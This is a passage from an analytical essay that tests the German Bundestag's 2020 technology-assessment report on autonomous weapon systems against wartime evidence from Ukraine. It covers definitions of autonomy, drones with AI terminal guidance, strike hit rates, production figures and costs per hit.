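# The German Bundestag's 2020 report on autonomous weapon systems, judged against the war in Ukraine

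## What the report is and which of its statements can be checked

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select a target and attack it without a person making either decision. In October 2020 the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) published a long study of such weapons for parliament, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl 2020). It surveys the technology and the states that were acquiring unmanned weapons, outlines how armed forces might use more autonomous ones, and examines whether such use could be lawful and morally defensible. The last chapter covers arms control and Germany's options. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine sixteen months after the study was published. Both armies have come to rely on very large numbers of drones, so the study can now be compared with a good deal of wartime experience.

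### Origin and evidence

TAB advises the Bundestag and its committees on scientific and technical change. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the office since 1990. According to the English summary of TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), the Bundestag's Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment sets the office's work programme, and each parliamentary party has a member in a standing group of rapporteurs.

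That committee commissioned the study of AWS in 2017 as part of a series on new technologies and arms control that it had started in 2001. Grünwald had co-written an earlier study in the series, on unmanned military systems, which the defence committee had initiated. In that study, *Status quo and perspectives of the military use of unmanned systems*, Petermann and Grünwald (2011) reported a declared aim of replacing human operators with autonomous systems as far as possible, and considered a more open discussion of growing autonomy indispensable. The commissioning committee's chairman and six rapporteurs noted in the foreword to the parliamentary edition of the Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) that the 2011 study had not focused on autonomous combat. They called the new study a sound and valuable basis for parliament's coming work on the subject.

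Much of the evidence in the 2020 report comes from three expert opinions that TAB commissioned, all dating from 2017. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud wrote about the technology. Christian Alwardt and three colleagues at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg wrote about security and arms control. Bernhard Koch and Bernhard Rinke, of Hamburg's Institute for Theology and Peace, wrote about ethics. The opinion by Alwardt and colleagues is a main basis for the chapters on the spread of unmanned weapons, their possible uses, their effects on security, and arms control. Those chapters contain most of the statements that can be checked against the war in Ukraine.

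Grünwald and Kehl dated the report's completion to the end of 2018, but in the next sentence they listed a UN expert meeting of March 2019 among the developments shortly before completion. They probably finished the main text around the turn of the year and updated it afterwards. A footnote to a box on the US Defense Department's artificial intelligence strategy, presented on 12 February 2019, supports this. In it, they explained that the strategy had appeared after their editorial deadline, that they had added the box because of the strategy's importance, and that they had not been able to check every chapter for changes it might require. They also used footnotes and boxes for other late developments. A few newer facts did reach the main text, such as the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, but the analysis largely dates from 2017 and 2018.

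The authors therefore finished the main text about twenty months before publication and about three years before the invasion. Its forecasts deserve some leniency for being made that early. But members of parliament received the study in October 2020 as a current account of the field, so it is fairer to judge its descriptive passages by that date.

### Reception and later use

On 4 November 2020 TAB held a public expert discussion of the study. The news agency dpa reported on it under a headline about a possible loss of control, and the radio station Deutschlandfunk interviewed Grünwald. The Science Media Center, a German service that collects experts' comments for journalists, had gathered reactions the day before. In *Statement von Prof. Dr. Silja Vöneky für das Science Media Center Deutschland* (2020), the international lawyer Silja Vöneky found the overviews of definitions, technology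 and political prospects helpful. She thought the twelve pages on international law far too few, and she objected that the study treated some questions as ethical when they already have a legal basis.

Vöneky's main criticism concerned liability. Grünwald and Kehl had raised the prospect of strict liability, under which someone pays for damage without being at fault. Vöneky considered it completely unrealistic that states would agree to this for autonomous weapons, and she accused them of spreading unfounded legal optimism. She did not dispute their expectations about the technology or its spread. She is only one lawyer, and her comment does not show how soldiers or engineers read those chapters.

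The report says that reality might quickly overtake its picture of future AWS, that readers should not expect final judgements from it, and that someone should monitor the field continuously. If TAB has done so, it has not published the results as a new study under this project. Its project page, *Autonomous weapon systems*, gives 2020 as the end date and lists no follow-up. The page lists two items from before the invasion, an interview with Grünwald in the magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in February 2021 and a talk by him in Berlin in September 2021. It also lists press articles up to June 2024, the latest of them on artificial intelligence and accidental nuclear war.

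### What counted as an autonomous weapon

Grünwald and Kehl define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that carries out tasks on its own, with little or no external human control, and can respond purposefully to unforeseeable events in a complex and changing environment. At the time, TAB knew of no such weapon.

The requirement about unforeseeable events excludes many weapons. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, flies over an area, searches for radar signals that match stored patterns, and dives into their source to destroy it. Many definitions of an AWS are based on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target, and the Harpy clearly performs both. But it has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid programme, so many specialists call it automated rather than autonomous. The report describes "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" as points on a continuum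 of rising complexity, and says it is doubtful that sharp lines can be drawn between them.

The report's wording also shifts between its working definition, which allows for weak human control, and its summary, which denies that there are weapons that act without *any* human control. A weapon whose supervisor can do very little might meet the definition without contradicting the denial. To judge whether the war has made the statement that AWS do not exist outdated, one first has to choose between these versions.

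The report gives reasons for not using a stricter definition. Definitions based on technical features may become obsolete. Those based on the degree of human control are hard to test, because a tester would have to evaluate the person as part of the system. Those based on function include weapons that have been in service for decades. The report considers it most promising to combine these approaches step by step, provided that negotiators keep the definition separate from the question of what to ban. It argues that an analysis of consequences needs only a plausible description of the relevant features and can leave open whether a particular weapon meets a strict definition.

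They also distrusted the politics of defining these weapons. Governments tend to assume that the definition will settle what a treaty forbids, so they favour definitions that suit them, and some use the dispute to hold up negotiations. Vöneky doubted that definition is a real obstacle to a treaty. She pointed out that states defined the chemical weapons they banned, and could do the same here if they had the political will. This is compatible with the report's argument, which is about analysis rather than treaties. But the loose definition makes the report's forecasts harder to check, because later readers can count or discount almost any weapon with some software on board.

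The study also contains a simpler scheme, taken from Human Rights Watch, which sorts weapons by the role of the person. Someone "in the loop" orders the attack. Someone "on the loop" supervises and can override the weapon, and someone "out of the loop" has little or no part in the attack. Human Rights Watch added that a supervised weapon is in practice fully autonomous if the supervisor has little influence. Grünwald and Kehl set beside this a finer division by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who separates the choice of target from the decision to attack:

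| Who selects the target | Who decides on the attack | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | In the loop |
| Weapon proposes, person chooses | Person | In the loop |
| Weapon | Weapon, but a person must approve | On the loop |
| Weapon | Weapon, but a person can override it | On the loop |
| Weapon | Weapon | Out of the loop |

A person who must approve each attack counts here as on the loop, although one could equally say that this person gives the order and is therefore in the loop. According to the report, the scheme is popular because it is simple enough for lay people to grasp at once, but that simplicity also makes it much too coarse. Military decisions involve many interlocking loops, from setting war aims to planning missions and choosing weapons, and people who demand a "human in the loop" often don't make clear which loop they mean. An officer who assigns a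 Harpy its search area, for example, makes an important decision about the attack but doesn't choose which radar station the drone will hit. The report therefore does not accept the scheme as a way of setting a minimum level of human control. The scheme is still useful as shorthand if one specifies which decision is at issue.

### Four kinds of statement

Some passages in the study describe conditions at the time, such as the statement that operators normally release the weapons of combat drones by remote control. Readers can check such claims against what was known in 2020, and later events cannot make them wrong. Other passages are harder to judge. The chapter on security, citing conflict research from 2018, describes the classic war between two sovereign states as increasingly giving way to other forms of conflict. This may have been a fair description of a historical trend, but it would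 have badly misled a member of parliament who took it as a guide to the 2020s.

Other passages express an expectation about a trend. According to the report, states, and by no means only the great military powers, were driving the spread of armed drones and would continue to do so for the foreseeable future. Events can contradict such an expectation, so it is worth checking, even though "the foreseeable future" has no definite end.

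Much of the chapter on security consists of possibilities, which the authors marked with the German *könnte* ("could"). For example, states or other actors could convert civilian technology into small AWS with less range, payload or reliability than purpose-built ones. The authors also listed opposite possibilities for crises, so either outcome would be consistent with the report. AWS could give leaders more information and more time to think, or they could speed events up until an escalation begins that no one intended.

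Translation can make such sentences sound more certain. According to the German conclusion, the growing use of automated and autonomous weapons could be a paradigm shift that would revolutionise warfare in this century. TAB's English summary describes a shift that "will revolutionise warfare", which is a firmer forecast, so the German text has to be the standard.

Finally, the report gives advice, such as recommending that Germany stay active in the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Readers can ask whether the government followed this advice and whether the assumptions behind it were sound, though the advice itself is neither true nor false.

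### The verdicts

Giving the report an overall score would be arbitrary, because scoring a forecast requires a probability and a date. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 60 per cent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a forecast of 5 per cent scores about 0.90. The word "could" is compatible with both probabilities, so the score would depend on a number the reader had made up. Without a date, an event that has not happened can always happen later.

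Several of the dates in the study come from other sources. The British defence ministry thought it likely that automated systems would be highly adaptable by 2035, and the US Defense Department believed that China planned to produce up to 41,800 unmanned air and sea systems between 2014 and 2023. Grünwald and Kehl reported these claims without giving their own probabilities.

Four verdicts have to serve instead:

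- *Borne out*: the evidence agrees with the statement as the authors worded it, qualifications included.
- *Partly borne out*: the direction was right but the scale, the actors or the mechanism were not, or only part of the statement holds.
- *Contradicted*: events went the other way, or a description was already wrong in October 2020.
- *Untestable*: the wording fits every outcome, the necessary information is secret, or the situation that the statement presupposes has not arisen.

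A statement in the report that something could happen deserves little credit even if it does happen, because the event shows only that it was possible. The report's advice is not judged here, but the factual assumptions behind it can be.

Statements about AWS in particular are harder to check because many drones in Ukraine are steered by a pilot over radio, and their effects are not evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. The report notes that some of its arguments about security already applied to remotely controlled systems, while others depended on autonomy. Experience with piloted drones can be used to test the first group, but a claim about machines setting off an escalation between themselves needs other evidence.

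How much the authors are to blame for a mistake is a separate question. Grünwald and Kehl cautioned that applying today's ways of thinking to tomorrow's technology can mislead, because breaks with existing structures and traditions are hard to foresee. This is true but very general, and they gave members of parliament no hint of where such a break might come. The caution can excuse them for missing a change that only the war brought about, but it is a poor excuse where the evidence was already public when the study went to parliament.

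## Whether weapons choose their own targets

By 2020, machines could already search for, track and rank targets, and steer missiles into them. Grünwald and Kehl acknowledged this in their summary, but added that a human commander or operator still selected the target, decided on the attack and released the weapon. They wrote that autonomous weapon systems in the strict sense did not yet exist.

The sentence about human selection was too broad even then, and examples in the same summary contradict it. Two are the radar-seeking Harpy and its successor, the Harop. Britain's Brimstone missile, once launched, could in principle search for targets by their stored signatures. Germany's MANTIS air defence guns, once switched on, could identify and shoot at small, fast objects, in principle without further human action. The sentence did hold for advanced combat drones, whose weapons people normally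 released by remote control.

### Jamming and two answers to it

Grünwald and Kehl gave two military reasons for wanting AWS. These weapons need no communication link to a base station, and they can react faster because they don't have to wait for data to travel or for a person to decide. In their chapter on possible uses, Grünwald and Kehl added that an enemy can detect a radio link, block it, feed it false signals or hack it, and that a weapon that operates alone for longer gives the enemy fewer opportunities to do so.

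The war in Ukraine has tested this argument on a large scale. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by the picture from its camera, and both the picture and the commands usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, and the pilot loses control. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target in the picture while the link still works, and software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it over the last stretch of the flight. The defence publisher Janes reported that Ukraine was deploying drones of this kind against pre-selected targets to make them less susceptible to jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen.

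Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which avoid radio jamming while keeping a pilot in control. The drone unwinds a thin cable that carries video and commands, so a radio jammer cannot block them. Sass's *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* puts the range of such drones at up to 30 kilometres. The cable limits where the drone can go, but the pilot can watch the target until impact and can still turn the drone away. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan expected fibre-optic drones to become more common over the following year. His unit had tested AI targeting, which he called "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly on vehicles moving over uneven ground.

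The war has borne out the report's statement that autonomy would reduce exposure to jamming. But jamming does not inevitably lead to autonomy, because a pilot can control a drone through a cable instead. In their passage on communication links, Grünwald and Kehl recommended encryption and other protection for the links that remained, but did not consider a cable. They did recognise that without a link, nobody can step in if the operation goes wrong. Terminal guidance has this drawback on a small scale, since the software is most useful when the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

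Speed, the other attraction, has mattered less so far. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in an interview that AI systems could eventually become so fast that people would slow decisions down, but that Ukraine still worked on the principle of keeping a human in the loop (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). A shortage of soldiers has been a more immediate motive, because one operator could direct several drones that guide themselves. The Bundestag report mentions this reduction in personnel only in connection with swarms.

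### Hit rates and numbers

The best-known figures on hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It put the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so these are estimates by people who use or sell the equipment. The study does not present them as results of a controlled trial. The standard for a hit was also generous, since Ukrainian forces expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point on the target.

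The figures are roughly consistent with one another. If each drone independently hits with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit, which is five to ten at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. CSIS reported a fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. However, its statement that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed fits only a starting rate of about 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The benefit must also depend on how heavily the enemy jams and how skilled the pilot is, because guidance compensates for both jamming and lack of skill. It would presumably be much smaller compared with a fibre-optic drone flown by a skilled pilot.

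Software that finds targets itself has a poorer record than software that follows a target a pilot has marked. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, including tanks standing in fields. The founder of a German company, Lancelot Systems, countered that its model identified Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. That percentage may only be the model's score for its own guess, which need not equal the share of guesses that are right. Grünwald and Kehl had warned of this in a box on perception, where a 95 per cent match with a tank's infrared signature becomes the statement "this is an enemy tank".

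The 2020 report also called progress in AI target recognition moderate, partly because training required large, high-quality datasets for every condition of use. Ukrainian companies partly avoided this obstacle by training small models on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and the companies can retrain them quickly. CSIS reported that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. But changes in weather or a target's appearance still cause problems. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, the Russians painted aircraft differently and laid tyres on them to confuse such software. The 2020 report had predicted that simple tricks of this sort, such as inflatable dummies, could be very effective.

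AI-guided drones were rare at first. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and the 10,000 it bought equalled about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. In mid-2025, however, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. The newsletter Trench Art dates their large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. These fixed-wing drones include the Hornet, an American loitering munition that can fly more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that this many were used in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance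 and targeting. Pilots were still flying most drones in 2026, according to Hunder.

### A marked vehicle and a lost link

Suppose a pilot marks a military lorry on a road, the link fails, and the drone follows the lorry round a bend and hits it. Something similar seems to have happened in the attack on the Russian airbases. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported Ukraine's account that the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost the signal.

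Under the report's definition, this drone is not an AWS. Nobody controls it in the last seconds, but it only pursues an object that a person has chosen. It would not respond purposefully if the lorry's driver stopped to pick up a group of children. Nor is it an AWS under the critical-functions test, which requires a weapon to both select and attack a target by itself. The software attacks the lorry and also tracks it, and the report counts tracking as part of selection, but the software did not choose the lorry.

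The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which gave the first official definition, is the clearest on this case. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. The directive allows such a weapon to use terminal guidance onto those targets. It also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform does not select new targets if it loses its communications link. The drone in the example is therefore semi-autonomous. The department reissued the directive in 2023 and, according to the definition given by CSIS, kept the test of whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

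The pilot could instead give the drone a direction and a picture of a lorry, and the drone would attack the first lorry that matches. It would then resemble the Harpy, with a camera in place of a radar receiver.

| Case | Report's definition | Critical functions | US definition of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot marks a lorry, the link fails, the drone hits it | Not an AWS | Not an AWS | Semi-autonomous |
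| Drone attacks the first lorry that matches a picture | Doubtful | AWS | Autonomous, unless "lorries here" is a target group that a person selected |
| Harpy attacks a radar in its search area | Automated rather than autonomous | AWS | Autonomous, with the same reservation |

Grünwald and Kehl had raised the reservation in the last column. They found the American distinction unconvincing because the directive did not explain what it means for a person to select a target, or who counts as the operator (for example, whether the programmer who picks the training data might). They also objected that a semi-autonomous weapon has all the technical abilities it needs to work autonomously. This objection goes too far for simple terminal guidance, since software that can follow a marked object may be unable to find one. It applies much better to drones that also recognise targets, where the difference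 between semi-autonomous and autonomous operation may be only a setting.

### Attacks in which software may have selected the target

The first widely discussed case predates the report but became public only afterwards. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described fighting in Libya a year earlier, in which drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had pursued retreating troops. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not show that a Kargu-2 had done so in Libya or had killed anybody, and the manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

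The evidence from Ukraine is stronger, and most of it concerns a Russian strike drone called the V2U. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the drone's key feature as the ability to search for and select targets autonomously with AI. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* noted that the hardware would allow this if the Russians had trained the software well, but that the assessment probably involved a lot of nuance. A captured computer can show what a drone might do, but showing what happened in a particular attack takes more evidence.

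In spring 2026 V2U drones began to hit petrol stations in Kharkiv. The city's mayor counted 15 strikes on 11 stations in a week and said that the Russians had programmed the drones specifically for such targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026). Regional prosecutors also identified the weapons as V2U drones with AI, according to preliminary data cited in Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv*. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Zelenskyy, explained that such a drone needs neither a satellite signal nor a specific target. Its users can give it a picture of a warehouse, send it in a direction and have it attack the first warehouse it detects. He added that Russia had put AI on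 the Molniya, its cheapest drone, along the entire front.

If this is right, software selected individual targets in some of these attacks. But petrol stations are fixed and mapped, so a planner could have picked each one in advance and used the camera only for navigation, and the wreckage might look much the same. The witnesses are also Ukrainian officials or advisers, who have reason to stress the danger, although Beskrestnov's admission that Russia was ahead reflects poorly on his own side. The same doubts apply to a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls it one of the first confirmed cases of lethal force by AI without real-time human oversight, but this source is a machine-written summary of press coverage.

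Ukraine may be doing the same with the Hornet. Rozouvan writes that its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, wrote that drones of this class home in on their targets "semi-autonomously". Both descriptions could be true of the same drone on different missions.

Other specialists still maintain that full autonomy has not arrived. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported in September that both countries had deployed semi-autonomous drones and were racing towards fully autonomous ones. Most of Euromaidan Press's interviewees agreed, though one developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Euromaidan Press defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that navigates,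 detects, selects and strikes without a human pilot. The Harpy has done that against radars for decades, so the claim that full autonomy has not arrived makes sense only for weapons that can handle many kinds of target in cluttered surroundings. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", which can make weapons sound more independent than they are. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines remotely.

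Software has therefore probably selected the target in some attacks since 2025, although the public evidence does not prove this for any particular attack. Such attacks are still a small part of the drone war, which people mostly conduct by remote control.

### Distinction, proportionality and civilian harm

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Grünwald and Kehl doubted that software could meet either duty in the foreseeable future. On distinction, they argued mainly that it takes far more than recognising objects, because an attacker must also understand the situation, people's behaviour and ultimately their intentions. Proportionality requires weighing military gains against human lives, which have no common measure. They thought AWS most likely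 to satisfy a third duty, precaution, which includes choosing the means that harms civilians least.

Most of the evidence on civilian harm from drones has little bearing on these doubts because it concerns piloted weapons. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed almost 400 civilians in Ukraine and injured more than 2,600 by the end of April 2025. Pilots usually steer such drones by live video. The strikes on petrol stations allow an unusually direct comparison. Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone hits gas station in Kharkiv, injures woman* (2026) reported that a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Kharkiv on 7 July 2026 and injured a 53-year-old woman. This drone was connected by fibre-optic cable, so a pilot could have watched the target until impact.

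The evidence on civilian harm from autonomous target selection consists mainly of the V2U strikes and some September 2025 reports of injuries at a market, which OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collected. Even these cases may not show software failing to tell civilian from military objects. If the mayor of Kharkiv is right, the drones hit the kind of object that their programmers had chosen, and people rather than the software failed to make the distinction. But the software could not detect who was standing at the pumps and break off the attack. The Harpy is easier to defend on this point, because an active air defence radar is almost always a military object, while the outline of a building or a lorry often doesn't show who is using it.

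The doubts about distinction and proportionality have held up so far, but on limited evidence. The Ukrainian officer complained that software overlooks tanks, which is a military problem. The legal concern is the opposite error, mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank, and the interviews include no rate for that. TAB used the example of a wounded soldier who tries to surrender to an AWS, which would have to interpret his signals. Russian soldiers have since surrendered to Ukrainian drones and ground robots, but people were watching through the cameras, so these cases don't show whether a machine could interpret such signals. The problem is smaller with terminal guidance, since the pilot can judge the target and its surroundings before marking it. Compliance with the law then depends on software only if something changes in the remaining seconds.

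### Whether "not yet" can be refuted

A critic could say that the report's definition makes its "not yet" impossible to disprove. Whatever a weapon does, someone could call its program rigid and its surroundings too simple, as many specialists did with the Harpy. Grünwald and Kehl themselves quoted a joke among computer scientists that people stop calling something AI, and call it software, as soon as it works. Read literally, the summary's phrase "without any human control" would exclude every weapon, because a person always builds, programs and launches it.

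The Bundestag report did not, however, use its definition to dismiss existing weapons. It classed the Harpy and similar systems as possible precursors of AWS and described what they could do. To meet the report's working definition, which allows for weak human control, a weapon would have to be sent into a town with only a general task and deal sensibly with events its programmers had not provided for. For example, it might break off an attack when a bus drives between it and a tank. Repeated success at this, in trials or in recordings from combat, would refute "not yet". The public evidence on the V2U and the Hornet includes no record of such success.

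The defence works for the definition but less well for the sentence most readers will remember. Autonomous weapons existed long before 2020 by the critical-functions test, but they may still not exist by the report's own standard, even if a drone can now look for a petrol station and attack it with nobody watching. Grünwald and Kehl's statement is borne out as worded, but a member of parliament who wanted to know whether machines were already choosing targets would have learned more from their paragraph on the Harpy.

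## Who has the weapons and what they cost

Grünwald and Kehl measured the spread of unmanned weapons mainly by counting the states with advanced MALE combat drones, large aircraft such as the American Reaper that can fly for 24 to 48 hours. Three states had them in 2008 and 15 in 2015. When they wrote the report, Grünwald and Kehl assumed that at least 30 states had them and that ten had used them in combat. They considered these drones the best guide to how autonomous weapons might spread. Unmanned ground and sea vehicles were mostly unarmed, and there was hardly any public data on who owned them.

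The count was rough, and according to a footnote, the usual database gives only approximate values. The report's table lists 23 owners, three of which (France, the Netherlands and Spain) had not yet armed their drones. The text names the US, China and Israel as the main exporters and omits Turkey, although Ukraine had bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in 2019 and Azerbaijan was using the same model against Armenia when the report came out. The table came from a 2017 expert opinion, which was too old for a market changing this fast.

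The table also lists Ukraine among ten producers of advanced combat drones and Russia among the countries still developing them, which was a poor guide to the coming war. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences. According to the report, existing combat drones could hardly defend themselves in contested airspace, and a helicopter crew could bring one down by flying alongside and shooting at it. The war has confirmed that they are vulnerable, which is a good reason not to judge a country's strength by its MALE drones.

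Grünwald and Kehl knew that Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State also had armed drones, but they expected states to drive the spread because these groups' drones were mostly very small and simple. They were right about states, since the Russian and Ukrainian governments now order drones by the million. But most of these are the small, simple kind that the report had discounted.

### How many drones

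At the end of 2023 President Zelenskyy announced a plan to build about a million drones in a year. In July 2026 he said output had reached 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). At 10 million a year, Ukraine builds as many drones in about a day and a half as the 41,800 unmanned systems the US Defense Department thought China might build in a decade, although most of the Ukrainian drones are far smaller. Zelenskyy's figure covers all types of drone, and he has an interest in impressing both donors and Moscow.

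Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. His estimate, reported in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (RBC-Ukraine, Ukrainian edition), fits Zelenskyy's total but isn't an official count. In July the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia had reported a lower number, a plan for 7 million, in *Wyprzedzili w produkcji USA i kraje NATO. Zbudują 7 mln latających zabójców*.

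Procurement figures show that output is rising but not how high it is. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, misreports this as a 370 per cent rise in national production. The rise was almost 270 per cent, and it was in deliveries to one agency.

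Most public figures for Russia come from Ukraine, its enemy. According to РБК-Україна, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian intelligence put the 2026 figure at 7.3 million. Both 2026 figures are for planned production, and factories may make fewer.

Long-range one-way drones are much rarer. Zelenskyy said in August 2026 that Ukraine was averaging 300 a day, about 110,000 a year, and wanted 1,000 a day. It is unclear whether he meant drones built or launched, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) has launches in the headline and production in the text. The French analyst Clément Molin had counted an average of 237 launches a day in April, using statements by the Russian defence ministry and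 the Ukrainian air force, which both have reasons to distort their numbers. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, estimated in January 2026 that Russia was producing about 400 drones a day of the Iranian-designed Shahed family, which Russia builds as the Geran.

### What share of the losses

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, estimated that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In January 2026, Zelenskyy said that drones destroyed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets and that Ukraine had video of almost 820,000 drone hits from 2025.

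These shares probably overstate the role of drones. Drones film their own attacks, while shells and mines usually leave no such record, and Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment for hits they can prove on video. A drone may also be credited with destroying a vehicle that a mine had already stopped. Watling and Reynolds themselves stressed that drones worked best together with artillery. Even if the true shares are much lower, small drones have become one of the main causes of loss in this war, and nothing in the 2020 report would have led a member of parliament to expect that.

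The war also contradicts one of the report's claims about who is at risk. Grünwald and Kehl described a trend towards lower risk for soldiers of technologically advanced countries and higher risk for everyone else, and they expected AWS to strengthen it. In Ukraine both armies have advanced drones and use them to hunt individual soldiers. Firsov attributed rising Russian losses to the number of drones, and said that the Russians used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 but now attack in groups of two to four. The report's claim may still hold where only one side has such weapons.

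### The price of a hit

The Bundestag report examined lower cost as one of three common arguments for AWS and considered it unproven. The British defence ministry had found that unmanned aircraft could cost as much to operate as crewed ones, or more, because they need ground stations, networks and logistics. An hour's flight cost about $49,000 with the unmanned Global Hawk and about $31,000 with the crewed U-2, both spy planes. But drone pilots can train largely in simulators, and one operator might handle several aircraft. The report added that a direct comparison is often impossible because the two kinds of aircraft do different jobs.

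This was a fair judgement on large, reusable aircraft. For a single-use weapon, the useful figure is the cost per hit, which is the unit price divided by the share that hit. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a price of $400 for an FPV drone. The table below combines this price with the hit rates from CSIS, using 75 per cent for guided drones. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, so at best 40 per cent hit.

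| Share of drones that hit | Drones per hit | Cost of drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | $4,000 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | $2,000 |
| 40 per cent | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| 75 per cent, with guidance | 1.3 | $533, plus 1.3 times the price of the guidance |

For a unit that hits 20 per cent of the time without guidance, guidance pays for itself if it adds less than $1,100 to the cost of each drone. For a skilled unit that hits 40 per cent of the time, the limit is $350.

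The helicopter cost 47,500 times as much as the drone, but that ratio excludes the drones that missed. If only one drone in ten hit a helicopter and only one hit in a hundred destroyed it, the army would use up 1,000 drones, worth $400,000, for each helicopter destroyed. That is still only about 2 per cent of the helicopter's price. This estimate excludes the pilots, the reconnaissance drones and the long wait for a helicopter to come within range. Watling and Reynolds also reported that most FPV drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them.

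Long-range drones cost far more. CSIS has used a figure of $35,000 for a Shahed, and press reports in 2025 put Ukraine's FP-1 at about $55,000. Defenders can now use cheaper drones to intercept them. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Powers's newspaper that its interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each and bring down Gerans. The charity raises money for these drones and gave no success rate, but even if only one in ten succeeded, the interceptors would cost less than $20,000 for each Geran brought down, which is less than the Geran itself costs.

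### Civilian parts and cheap swarms

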